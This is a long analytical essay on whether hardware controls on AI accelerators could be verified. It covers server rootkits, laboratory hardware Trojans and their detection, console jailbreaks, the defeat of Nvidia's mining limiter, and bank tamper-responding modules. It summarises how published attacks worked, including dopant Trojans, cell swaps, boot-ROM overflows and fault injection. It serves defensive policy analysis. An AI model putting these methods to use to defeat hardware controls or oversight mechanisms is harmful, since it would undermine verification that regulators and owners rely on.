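A typical AI server combines several accelerators with one or two host processors, a management controller and the firmware that starts them all. Gigabyte and Supermicro both sell such servers, and Eclypsium lists both companies as users of MegaRAC. Binarly demonstrated its attacks on general-purpose Supermicro boards, so they may not work on every Supermicro AI server. EntrySign matters wherever the host processor is an unpatched AMD chip.

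A claim about identity is the safest of the four. On an Nvidia accelerator, the key that signs the report is inside the GPU, and neither the management controller nor the host's microcode can read it. Either might block or delay the report, but neither can produce a valid one for a GPU that isn't there. The statement about which software is running is much less secure, because the host produces it.

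A rootkit can undermine a chip's location claim if the management controller or the host supplies the time or relays the signals the chip uses to work out its position, because the rootkit can alter the time or signals before they reach the chip.

Claims about workload are even more vulnerable to tampering. Software on the host usually records how busy each accelerator is, and the management controller can report the server's power use and temperature. A regulator might compare the two sets of figures to see whether an owner had understated a training run, but an owner who has altered both the host software and the controller can make the figures agree. An electricity meter outside the owner's control would be a better check, although it measures a whole room or building and cannot separate one server's work from another's.

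Whether a rootkit can defeat a licence check depends on where the check takes place. If a program on the host checks the licence, altered microcode could change the result, though an owner with administrator rights may be able to bypass the check without altering microcode. If the accelerator checks the licence in its own hardware, a rootkit elsewhere in the server can only prevent the licence from arriving, which would stop the chip from running.

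Host and accelerator are less clearly separated in products such as AMD's Instinct MI300A, which puts Zen processor cores and GPU circuits in one package. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-36347*, an entry in a third-party database, lists the MI300A among the products affected by the microcode flaw. If AMD's records confirm this, the owner of an unpatched MI300A could have run unofficial microcode on the accelerator's processor cores. This would not necessarily give access to the keys or the GPU circuits, but an evaluator could no longer treat the vulnerable processor as separate from the accelerator.

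## Malicious changes made during chip design and manufacture

An attacker who changes an accelerator's circuits before delivery does not need access to the server afterwards, unlike one who installs a rootkit. Most defences against rootkits fail against such changes, because the boot ROM, fuses or report-signing circuit they rely on may itself have been altered.

Nvidia designs its accelerators but doesn't manufacture them. It sends a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, a layout file that gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire. The foundry turns the layout into masks, the stencils for printing circuits onto silicon, and uses them for every chip of that type. A saboteur at either company could therefore affect a whole product line with one change. So could a supplier of design software or ready-made circuit blocks.

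Most evidence about such sabotage comes from laboratories. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) said that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. That may mean Trojans are rare or hard to find.

### Three laboratory Trojans

*Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (King, Tucek and colleagues, 2008) describes two versions of a Trojan added to Leon3, an open-source processor, at the design stage, when engineers still describe the circuit in code. The original processor had 1,787,958 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a circuit. One version added 959 gates and switched off memory protection for any program that presented a secret sequence of bytes. The other added 1,341 gates and gave the processor a hidden mode for running code that other software couldn't see. After sending the machine a single network packet, the researchers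 could log in to any account with a password of their own. They ran the altered processor on an FPGA and did not manufacture a chip.

Engineers test a chip by feeding it inputs and checking the outputs. King and colleagues count at least 2^655,872 internal states in even a modest processor, so a test covers almost none of them and is very unlikely to hit a secret trigger by chance. The hidden mode slowed the processor by an average of 13 per cent if the attacker left it on, but a brief attack that cleaned up after itself caused almost no measurable delay.

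A foundry would have trouble adding a thousand gates to a finished layout, and an inspector with a microscope could see them. Becker and colleagues avoided both problems by adding nothing. Manufacturers dope silicon with traces of other elements to control how it conducts, and the wrong doping in a transistor can fix a circuit's output at 0 or 1. The researchers applied this to a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. It produces each number as

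r = E(K, c)

where E is AES encryption and K and c are 128-bit values that should be unpredictable. The Trojan fixes K, and all but n bits of c, at values the saboteur knows. The saboteur's chance of guessing r rises from 1 in 2^128 to 1 in 2^n.

In slides on the attack, Becker (2013) gives the example of n = 32, which leaves about 4 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try. The numbers still passed NIST's standard tests for randomness, because encrypted values look random even when someone can predict them. The generator's built-in self-test also did not detect the change, because it compares only a short checksum of the output with a stored value, and the altered circuit's incorrect output had the expected checksum. If an accelerator created its signing key with such a generator, the saboteur could work out the key and forge reports with valid signatures.

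For *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) had a malicious processor manufactured on a 65-nanometre process. Its trigger was a capacitor, a component that stores charge. The capacitor gained a little charge whenever a certain wire changed value, and the charge leaked away if the wire stopped changing. Ordinary programs rarely switched that wire, but the researchers' program switched it fast enough to fill the capacitor, which triggered a change that gave the program full privileges.

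The A2 attack needed as little as one extra gate and took up less than 0.08 per cent of the chip's area. It worked on all ten chips the team tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none of the varied ordinary test programs triggered it. Engineers normally verify a design with software that treats every signal as 0 or 1, so their simulations do not show the slow build-up of charge that triggers the attack.

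Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off for the saboteur. A dopant Trojan adds no parts for a microscope to find, but it's hard to give it an elaborate trigger, so ordinary testing is more likely to expose it. A more elaborate trigger hides the Trojan from tests but requires extra components and wires, which an inspector might see. An evaluator therefore needs to both test the chip and inspect it.

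### Comparing a chip with its design

*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a 2023 test of how well an electron microscope can find changes made during manufacture. The team, led by Endres Puschner and Steffen Becker, used four chips that team member Thorben Moos had already designed and had made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. These labels refer to manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. The team couldn't build Trojans into finished chips, so Moos altered the design files, and his colleagues had to find 40 places where the files no longer matched the silicon.

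The team prepared each chip with chemicals and mechanical tools and took several thousand images of its lowest layers. Software then compared the images with the design, one standard cell at a time. A standard cell is a small ready-made block that performs a simple logical operation. The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all those on the three older chips. The three misses were at 28 nanometres, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The software raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

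The result for the newest chip, made at 28 nanometres, is worse than the total suggests. In 24 of the 40 changes, six on each chip, Moos had swapped one standard cell for another. The software missed three of the six swaps on the 28-nanometre chip, which also accounted for 343 of the false alarms. These figures come from *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the images to find out whether a better microscope would have helped.

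Dorschel and colleagues compared pairs of cells by their vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. A pair scores 0.75, for example, if 12 of 16 dots line up. Pairs with different functions averaged between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips, but 0.5 on the 28-nanometre chip. The 28-nanometre cell library, the set of standard cells available to the designer, contained five pairs with different functions and identical dot patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre library had none.

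Most of the look-alike cells were logical opposites, such as one that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. A sharper image of the same layer wouldn't distinguish cells whose dots are in the same places. The new method found all 24 of the original swaps, though it also raised over 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. But a saboteur would look for the most deceptive swaps, which the 2023 team had not done. Using layouts for a small processor called Ibex, Dorschel and colleagues showed that two such swaps at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, would make the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They didn't manufacture these chips, and they concede that the sabotage would become obvious once a program tried something forbidden. A version that stayed dormant until triggered would need more swaps.

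Chip designers can prevent this kind of swap before manufacture. Leaving the nine problem cells out of the 28-nanometre design would make every cell in the chip look different from any cell that a saboteur could put in its place. This change increased the design's area by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent.

Finding altered doping takes more work. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that dopant Trojans become visible if the inspector images the contact layer, which takes up to 16 times as many pictures as a metal layer. These Trojans can therefore be detected, contrary to what Becker and colleagues had suggested, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that good images of the doping across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult to obtain.

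The chips in these studies are much less advanced than a current accelerator. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, and TSMC makes it on a process about five generations after 28 nanometres. The 2026 reanalysis used the same four chips as the 2023 study, so it has no measurements of newer chips. Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alike cells will become more common as circuits shrink, but they base this on only one 28-nanometre library.

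The number of cells is also a problem. At the 2023 rate of false alarms, an accelerator with a billion standard cells would produce about 330,000, and someone would have to check each one. If inspectors looked only at the root of trust, and it had 300,000 cells, they would have a manageable 100 or so alarms to check. But they could miss a Trojan in a neighbouring circuit that supplies the root of trust with its clock signal or random numbers.

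### Microsemi and Supermicro

Finding an unexpected function in a chip doesn't show why it is there. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported that the ProASIC3, a Microsemi FPGA with military and industrial customers, had undocumented functions accessible through its test port. They used a side-channel attack to extract a key that they said gave access to the chip's protected configuration. They called this a backdoor, and argued that the manufacturer had added it deliberately and could not remove it from chips already sold.

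Microsemi replied that it had not designed any feature to bypass its customers' security. It said the chip had an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, which it disabled in every chip it shipped. According to the company, nobody could enter the test mode on a customer's programmed chip without that customer's passcode. Some early press reports blamed China, but the researchers had presented no evidence of that, and an American company had designed the chip.

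Both sides agreed that the chip contained a test facility. They disagreed about whether an outsider could use it after delivery, which an experiment can answer, and about what its designers intended, which is much harder to establish. A manufacturer needs deep access to a faulty chip to find out what went wrong, and a spy would want the same access. An AI chip agreement would be more practical if it ignored intent and required the manufacturer to list every test function, say who holds the keys, and show that it permanently disables each function before sale. An undeclared function would then break the agreement whatever its purpose. Nvidia's accelerators could not pass such a review based on public documents alone, because those documents leave many of the GPU's readable registers unexplained.

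Whether Supermicro's server boards ever contained malicious chips is disputed. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek, relying largely on unnamed sources, reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips on the boards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro firmly denied the report. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon. Supermicro later said that an outside firm had tested samples of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021.

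Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards, though a single one could have largely vindicated Bloomberg. Finding clean boards cannot completely clear Supermicro, because the altered ones might have been in another batch. Still, many companies with good laboratories had strong reasons to look, so the absence of an altered board after eight years counts heavily against the story as Bloomberg told it. A few changed cells among billions on a chip are much harder to find than an extra part on a circuit board, so a government that accused a chip maker of building in a Trojan could sustain the accusation for even longer.

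### A hidden control and a hidden exemption

The buyer and the verifier in an AI chip agreement would worry about different Trojans. The buyer would fear a hidden control that lets the seller's government disable the chips or read what they compute, and would be most suspicious of the American designer. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about backdoors. The verifier would fear a hidden exemption, such as a secret signal that makes certain chips under-report their work or run without a licence, and would be most suspicious of any foundry or supplier the buyer can influence.

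The hidden exemption is probably harder to guard against than the hidden control. A hidden control usually needs an outside trigger, and the buyer decides what reaches the chips. Disconnecting the data centre from the internet would block a trigger like the network packet in King and colleagues' attack, although a built-in timer or an official software update could still set off a Trojan. The verifier can't block the trigger for an exemption, because the chip's owner wants to activate it and can give the chip any input.

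Comparing microscope images of a chip with its design files helps both sides detect a Trojan added by a dishonest foundry. It doesn't help either side detect one that the designer put in the original layout, because the silicon will match the files. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design was clean when it left the design house.

### Open designs, sampling and supervised manufacture

Publishing the design would let both sides look for hidden functions. King and colleagues' Trojans added 68 and 117 lines to a design of about 11,000 lines, and a careful reviewer might well notice additions that large. Nvidia is unlikely to publish the design of a whole accelerator, but it could publish the root of trust. OpenTitan already publishes a complete root of trust, which uses the Ibex processor. Dorschel and colleagues hid their Trojans in Ibex, so reviewers of an open design still need evidence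 that the foundry followed it. Yang and colleagues add that a public specification makes it easier for a saboteur at the foundry to find the right wires.

Inspectors can get some of that evidence by taking finished chips apart. If the foundry uses one set of masks for everything, a single chip could reveal the Trojan. If it altered only some batches, inspectors would need a random sample of perhaps 60 chips, as with the server boards. King and colleagues cite an estimate from 2000 that reverse-engineering one chip takes a week and costs up to $250,000, which would be up to $15 million for 60 chips. A modern accelerator would probably cost more. Most of the cost comes from preparing and photographing the chip, since Dorschel and colleagues needed only a laptop and about a day to analyse each of theirs.

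Under joint supervision, both sides would watch the chips being made. They could each keep a fingerprint of the approved layout, check that the foundry made its masks from that file, and follow the wafers through to packaging. Dorschel and colleagues recommend similar basic controls for any sensitive chip, including authenticated layout files and a log of every change. But a foundry takes months to make an advanced chip and guards its methods closely, so it would resist having foreign inspectors on the production line. The inspectors might also fail to recognise a changed doping step.

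These checks would be much easier on a small security chip made on an older process. Both sides could review its design, leave out the look-alike cells and inspect samples at a reasonable cost. The manufacturer could put this chip in the same package as the accelerator. As with an external monitor, the accelerator would still need its own circuit to enforce the security chip's decisions, and the foundry would have to make that circuit on the advanced process.

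The two governments could also each supply a security chip, and a report would count only if both chips had signed it. Forging a report would then require compromising two chips from rival suppliers. If licences also needed both signatures, either government could shut down the accelerators by withholding its own. This is the same control that the buyer feared, but it would be known to everyone rather than hidden.

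## Game consoles and Nvidia's mining limiter: controls in the owner's hands

Console owners have a reason to defeat their console's security, because doing so can let them play pirated games. Makers usually sell consoles for less than they cost to make and earn the money back on games, so every owner who plays pirated copies costs them money. In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019), a security engineer on Microsoft's Xbox team, said that makers had designed almost every console since the first Atari to prevent piracy, and that hackers had eventually defeated every design. He believed that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had ended this pattern.

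In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency. The cards were supposed to run at full speed for everything else, so the limiter is closer to a workload control on an AI accelerator than any console's controls are.

### The Nintendo Switch

Nintendo launched the Switch in March 2017 with Nvidia's Tegra X1 processor. In April 2018 Kate Temkin, of the hobbyist group ReSwitched, disclosed Fusée Gelée, her name for a flaw in the chip's boot ROM that let anyone with access to the USB port run their own code.

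The flaw was in a recovery mode that lets the manufacturer load software over USB when the chip can't start normally. This mode accepts only signed commands, but the chip has to exchange some messages with the connected computer before there is a signature to check. Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, explains that in a few of these exchanges the boot ROM let the connected computer set how much data to copy. If the computer requested too much, the copied data overwrote memory that the boot ROM was using to keep track of its work, an error called a buffer overflow. Supermicro's controllers had a related fault, since they relied on a table in a file they had not yet verified.

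The boot ROM lacked common protections against overflows, which Temkin attributes to a wish to keep the code simple and save space. Small code is one of Anderson's conditions, but it did not help here because nobody caught the mistake before manufacture.

An attacker's code ran before the chip locked its fuses, so it could read the secrets stored in them. A similar flaw in an accelerator could expose its signing key, which would undermine checks on the chip's identity as well as on its permission to run.

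Nvidia could not repair the chips already sold. The factory can add small corrections to the boot ROM, called ipatches, which are stored in fuses, but before shipping the chip, it blows another fuse to block further changes. According to Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018), ReSwitched put the number of consoles already shipped at 14.8 million. NIST's record of the flaw, *CVE-2018-6242*, covers several Tegra processors released before 2016, so other devices had it too.

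In an FAQ quoted by Kotaku Australia, Temkin defended the decision to block changes to the boot ROM after sale. If the ROM accepted corrections, anyone with a powerful enough attack could write their own and bypass the boot security. A designer of AI chips faces the same choice. Allowing later corrections would let an accelerator be fixed in the field, but the owner could try to attack the correction mechanism.

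New consoles were easier to fix. HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks* reported that Nintendo and Nvidia had started adding a boot ROM patch, called an ipatch, in the factory. The *FAQ* on the hobbyist site switch.hacks.guide says that consoles bought after about August 2018 probably have it, and that a later model, called Mariko, has corrected hardware. Hobbyists now needed a flaw in Nintendo's system software to get into the corrected consoles. They had one that worked on version 4.0.1. Nintendo had largely fixed it in version 5.0.0, but some corrected consoles were apparently still reaching shops with 4.0.1 installed.

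### The Xbox One

Microsoft released the Xbox One on 22 November 2013. Its designers assumed that the owner would attack every pin of the processor and might replace any other part with an imitation. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a firmware company's report on another of Chen's talks, says they therefore trusted only the processor. They treated everything it read from disk, flash memory and even main memory as possibly hostile. AMD helped build this chip, though it now considers physical attacks on memory out of scope for its server processors.

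The designers also limited what an attacker could gain from a single successful attack. Each stage of start-up had only the keys it needed, and those keys disappeared before the next stage began. A separate security processor used fuses to block old software versions. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a talk by Markus Gaasedelen, who eventually broke the console. The abstract describes keys that changed between versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run the next. Microsoft could therefore recover from a flaw in almost any layer except the boot ROM.

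According to 3mdeb, Microsoft aimed to make modifying a console cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600. The designers accepted that someone with a semiconductor laboratory might still break in.

Chen said in 2019 that neither the Xbox One nor the PlayStation 4 had been open to piracy in almost six years on sale. Kotaku dates the jailbreaking of the PlayStation 4 to 2016, so Chen was either mistaken about that console or using a stricter standard. Even the Xbox One may have been broken. According to 3mdeb, Chen described a group that bought several consoles, removed the silicon layer by layer, and worked out where to drill to disable the protections. This method would have been far too expensive for ordinary players.

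In March 2026, a little over 12 years after launch, Gaasedelen presented the first public break of the boot ROM, an attack called Bliss, at the RE//verse conference. He used fault injection, disturbing the chip's supply voltage twice during start-up, and took control of the security processor before it had checked any signature. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that the attack lets someone decrypt all the firmware and run unapproved code at every level. Microsoft can't fix the flaw on existing consoles.

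The boot ROM had only about 19 kilobytes of code. Microsoft had reviewed it heavily and added random delays and other countermeasures against this type of attack. The flaw in the Tegra's boot ROM was a programming mistake, but Gaasedelen made the Xbox chip execute its instructions incorrectly, which code review alone would not have prevented.

The attack usually fails. Semiconductor Engineering puts the odds of success at about 1 in 10,000 per attempt once the attacker has found good settings, which took millions of trial runs. *Xbox One впервые взломали*, on the Russian technology site iGuides, gives about one success per million starts.

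It also works only on the original Xbox One, not the later One S and One X, according to Kotaku. iGuides attributes this to a second check during start-up on the later models. Microsoft listed protection against such faults as a feature of the One X in slides for the talk *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018). It had therefore strengthened its hardware years before anyone publicly broke the original, although this doesn't prove that the later models would survive an equally determined attempt.

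The Xbox One probably resisted hacking for so long mainly because of its design, but weaker demand may also have helped. The PlayStation 4 outsold it two to one, so fewer people had a reason to spend years trying to hack it.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, gamers could not find graphics cards because people were buying them in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid them for doing huge numbers of repetitive calculations. In February, Nvidia introduced the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that was meant to recognise Ethereum mining and halve its speed. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* describes the limiter as a combination of hardware, firmware and driver changes.

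The limiter lasted about a month. On 15 March, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021) relayed a report that a new driver, version 470.05, restored full mining speed. Nvidia had distributed the driver to developers and confirmed that it had switched off the limiter by accident. Owners only had to install the driver, and Nvidia had no obvious way to take back copies already downloaded.

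Nvidia responded with a revised limiter called Lite Hash Rate, which it eventually put on every RTX 30 series card except the 3090. In August 2021 NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced a way to mine at 70 per cent of full speed on the limited cards.

On 23 February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ attacked Nvidia's corporate network. It claimed to have stolen a terabyte of data. In a demand quoted by the security company Venafi, the group threatened to publish a folder of hardware files unless Nvidia updated the cards' firmware to remove the limiter from the whole series. On 1 March it also told Nvidia to make its drivers open source. Nvidia did not remove the limiter at that point.

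The files that Lapsus$ leaked included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which Windows uses to identify a program's publisher. Within days, researchers found malware signed with them. The certificates had expired, but *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (ITPro, 2022) cites a security consultant who said Windows would still install a driver signed with one. He expected Microsoft to block the certificates soon.

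On 7 May 2022 NiceHash announced that it had fully unlocked all the limited cards except the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, and a separate team of testers confirmed the result, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Those two cards had a third version of the limiter, and NiceHash soon recovered 90 per cent of their speed as well.

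NiceHash had reached 70 per cent six months before the theft, so it evidently did not need the stolen files for most of the work. The full unlock came ten weeks after the theft, so the files might have helped with the rest.

In October 2022 users found that driver 522.25 no longer included the limiter. Nvidia had not mentioned the change in its release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). TechPowerUp thought that Nvidia wanted to clear unsold stock. eTeknix connected the change with Ethereum's move away from mining, which left the limiter with little purpose.

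### Time, cost and cause

| Control | Launch to public failure | Cost for each further device | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo Switch | About 13 months | Almost nothing | Coding mistake in the boot ROM | New consoles only |
| Xbox One, original model | A little over 12 years | Considerable skill and special equipment | Faults forced in the chip | None for existing consoles |
| Mining limiter, 2021 driver | About a month | Nothing | Nvidia's own mistake | Revised limiter |
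| Mining limiter, NiceHash | 6 months to 70 per cent, 15 months to 100 per cent | Nothing | Third-party mining software | Revised again, then mostly defeated |

Putting a control in silicon did not by itself make it last. The Switch's boot ROM lasted about as long as Nvidia's limiter did before NiceHash defeated it completely. The Xbox One differed from both because its designers planned for a hostile owner with tools and made most layers replaceable. The sample is small, and attackers did not put equal effort into the three products, so the differences in time are only a rough guide.

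The cost of repeating an attack matters more to a regulator than the date it first succeeded. Temkin's attack and NiceHash's software were class breaks that an owner could apply for little more than the price of a cable or a download. The Xbox attack affects every original Xbox One in principle, but most owners could not carry it out. By Microsoft's $600 standard, the console may still be secure against an ordinary player. That could change if somebody builds the attack into a modchip, a small circuit board that fits inside a console. Modchips for earlier consoles cost about $50.

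None of these controls failed because of a stolen key. The theft from Nvidia still matters because Nvidia would sign the firmware for most AI accelerators. A certificate for Windows programs does not let anyone sign that firmware, but a thief with the firmware key could write a version that did not enforce an export control, and every chip that trusted the key would accept it. Nvidia should keep such a key in dedicated hardware, away from its corporate network. The chips also need a way to stop trusting the key, and it has to be enforced. The stolen certificates had expired, but Windows did not enforce their end dates.

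The limiter also failed because Nvidia alone decided which drivers to publish. Nvidia switched it off once by mistake and later ended it for commercial reasons. In an AI chip agreement, the accelerator could require the regulator's signature as well as Nvidia's on any firmware that affects the control. The regulator might then catch a mistaken release, and Nvidia could not quietly drop the control to suit its business. But Nvidia would have to wait for the regulator before shipping an urgent fix.

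### How far the comparison holds for accelerators

An AI accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, so Microsoft's $600 threshold would be far too low. A company might pay several thousand dollars per chip to escape an export control. The chip's high price protects it a little, because a hobbyist can't afford to destroy several while learning to attack it. But a company with 10,000 accelerators could destroy ten and lose only 0.1% of its stock.

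A low success rate would also be less of an obstacle for a data centre than for a player. Suppose an attack works once in 10,000 attempts and each attempt takes ten seconds. The average wait is then about 28 hours, which is too long for a player who has to repeat the attack every time the console restarts. An accelerator may run for weeks between restarts, and its owner can automate the attempts and work on many chips at once. At one success in a million, the average wait would be almost four months, which might deter even a patient owner. Nvidia's recent accelerators have countermeasures against fault injection, but the Xbox One had them too, so they may not be enough to prevent an attack.

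Far more people study consoles than accelerators, which helps attackers but also means that the public learns about flaws. According to TechCrunch, the group fail0verflow publicly noted the Tegra flaw in January 2018, and Temkin's group found it independently. Temkin brought her disclosure forward partly because a third group planned to sell what seemed to be an equivalent attack. A state that broke an accelerator's root of trust would have strong reason to keep quiet, so the chip might keep producing valid reports for years after it stopped being trustworthy. The regulator would need her own team to attack the chips, with the budget and access she expects a hostile owner to have.

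Console makers can also withhold online features from owners who refuse an update, a penalty that a regulator can't always copy. In September 2026 somebody released a jailbreak for the PlayStation 5 that worked on system software up to version 13.60. Sony issued an update that owners had to install to use online features (Barr, 2026, *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End*). Many players want those features enough to accept the update. But a company can train a model in a data centre with no connection to Nvidia, although it may still want Nvidia's newer drivers for their speed.

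On the other hand, AI chips in a large data centre are easier to inspect than consoles in millions of homes, which would be impossible to inspect. A large data centre is hard to hide and uses a great deal of electricity. If the owner has agreed to visits, inspectors can count the accelerators and take samples, but they would have to look at more than the outside of the chip. The Switch attack works over a cable and NiceHash's needed only software, so neither had to leave a mark on the processor.

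Accelerators also have to resist attack for less time, because a chip that is no longer competitive after five or six years doesn't need a root of trust that lasts twelve. Given the Xbox One's record, five or six years looks achievable for a company that treats its own customers as potential attackers from the start of the design and can fix flaws in later models.

That record comes from a period when the work took rare skills, and this may be changing. *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that somebody has jailbroken the console with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, although the jailbreak has limitations. Barr writes that people who can't program are now using AI tools to get into their devices. These tools can't do physical work such as soldering, but they could shorten the search for coding mistakes like the Tegra's. A chip maker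 has an advantage because it can use them for the same search before it commits the boot ROM to silicon.

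## Tamper-responding modules and tamper-evident seals

Banks had to guard secrets from people with physical access long before Microsoft designed the Xbox One. Cash machine networks use secret keys to protect customers' PINs, and a dishonest employee or repair engineer may be alone with the computer that holds those keys. Banks therefore keep the keys in hardware security modules, small sealed computers that erase their keys when somebody breaks in.

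*Tamper Resistance*, a chapter in a textbook by Ross Anderson of Cambridge University (not the Anderson who wrote the Air Force study), describes how attackers could get past the early designs. The first modules cut power to the key memory when somebody opened the lid, but an attacker could cut through the casing instead. Designers added light sensors and tilt switches, but a repair engineer could disable these on one visit and take the keys on the next. Later modules had their core set in hard epoxy, which a patient attacker could scrape away with a knife.

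### IBM's 4758

IBM's 4758, the leading product of its kind in the early 2000s, was a card that plugged into a server. An attacker working inwards would meet a layer of potting material, then a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors, then an aluminium shield, then the circuits. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* explains that the potting and the sheet are chemically similar, so removing the potting is very likely to damage the sheet. If a conductor broke, the card erased its keys.

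The card keeps its most important keys in a small memory that needs a battery to retain its contents. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001), the designers' own account, says that hardware erases this memory because software would be too slow and unreliable. The card also has flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and no device can guarantee enough power to erase flash during an attack. The designers therefore encrypted the sensitive data in flash and kept the encryption key in the battery-backed memory. Erasing that key makes the data unreadable.

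An attacker might try to stop the memory from losing its data. Below about −20 °C, this type of memory can hold data for a while after the power is cut, perhaps long enough for someone to cut through the barrier. X-rays can also fix the data in place. The card has sensors for temperature, radiation and abnormal voltage, and erases its keys if any of them detects an attack.

Each card generates its own secret in the factory, so an attacker who opens one card learns nothing about the keys in another. The card's sensors are already on when it leaves the factory. Dyer and colleagues point out that a card that has erased its secrets might still run the same application but can no longer prove its identity. An accelerator built the same way would stop signing reports after an attack but could keep training models.

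### What the highest rating covers

The US government rates such modules under the FIPS 140 standard, and licensed laboratories test them. In outline, level 1 requires ordinary production-quality parts, and level 2 requires tampering to leave visible evidence. Level 3 adds a strong enclosure and requires the module to erase its keys when someone opens a cover. At level 4, the module must detect attempts to get in from any direction and cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures. Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the 4758 earned the first level 4 certificate.

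Level 3 is much weaker than the numbering suggests. IBM's engineers originally proposed six levels, and the government adopted the first three and the sixth, which became level 4. Ross Anderson writes that experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. An export rule that required FIPS certification without specifying a level could therefore provide very little protection against an accelerator's owner.

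Ross Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the IBM 4758 between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way through its hardware. Anderson says a later IBM module, the 4765, is not hugely different. This is better evidence of security than exists for most products, though a national laboratory that had succeeded would probably not have published the result. These modules usually sit in a bank's guarded computer room, whereas an accelerator's owner could work on it undisturbed for months.

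### A break through the command interface

In November 2001 Richard Clayton and Mike Bond of Cambridge showed they could extract the keys from a 4758 without touching the enclosure. They attacked the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the software banks used to send commands to the card. A combination of permitted commands released keys in a weakly protected form.

The attack needed an insider with one particular permission and about 20 minutes' access to the card, according to the University of Cambridge. It also took a $995 FPGA board and about two days of computing. Clayton and Bond's *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* reduces the access time to a single 10-minute session. The method applied to any 4758 running that version of the software.

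IBM replied that a well-run bank would not give one insider that much freedom, and that the card's FIPS certification was unaffected. The researchers agreed about the certification, because it covered the hardware and firmware but not CCA, which was older than the card and came free with it. They complained that only a very knowledgeable buyer would understand the difference.

IBM released a repaired version of CCA on 5 February 2002. It split key loading between two people, so that whoever checked a key could no longer change it. Customers upgrading for other reasons could switch these fixes off. Arnold (2002), in *Re*, a mailing-list post from an IBM address, said nobody had reported an attack on a card using this method.

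Later breaks of expensive modules have followed the same pattern. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a buffer overflow in a Gemalto module by testing an emulator that came with its development kit. They could then install their own firmware and read out all the secrets. IBM was still correcting CCA in March 2025, when it told customers in a security bulletin to download a newer version (IBM, 2025).

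An enclosure around the memory would have stopped some of the attacks on AI servers, because fitting an interposer would have triggered the erasure. It would not have stopped EntrySign or the attack on Supermicro's firmware check, which used files that the machine accepted as genuine, because every useful enclosure has to let files and commands in. An accelerator also accepts far more kinds of command than a bank's module does.

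### Enclosing an accelerator

The IBM 4758 used a 99-megahertz processor, and even that was hard to cool. Dyer and colleagues say the sealed package limited how fast the parts inside could run. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts. Its heat has to leave through a metal plate or flowing liquid, so the barrier needs an opening, and designers have to make sure an attacker can't use it.

Repair is easier if the enclosure is small. The better bank modules keep batteries and other replaceable parts outside the protected core. In an AI server, fans, power supplies and network cards could also stay outside. An enclosure around the whole server would protect the connections between accelerators, but replacing a failed part would set off the erasure, which might take eight accelerators out of service at once.

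False alarms are a bigger problem for a data centre than for a bank with a few modules. More sensitive sensors catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms, which destroy keys. Ross Anderson considers temperature the worst cause of false alarms, because an aircraft hold can reach −40 °C. His group bought modules on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived.

If a data centre has 100,000 enclosed accelerators and 1 per cent of them have a false alarm each year, it will have 1,000 false alarms a year, or almost three a day. The owner would reasonably want a way to restore these accelerators, but a dishonest owner could open one and claim the alarm was false. So the manufacturer would have to take each device back and examine it before issuing new keys. Even then, it could not restore a chip that the tamper response had permanently disabled.

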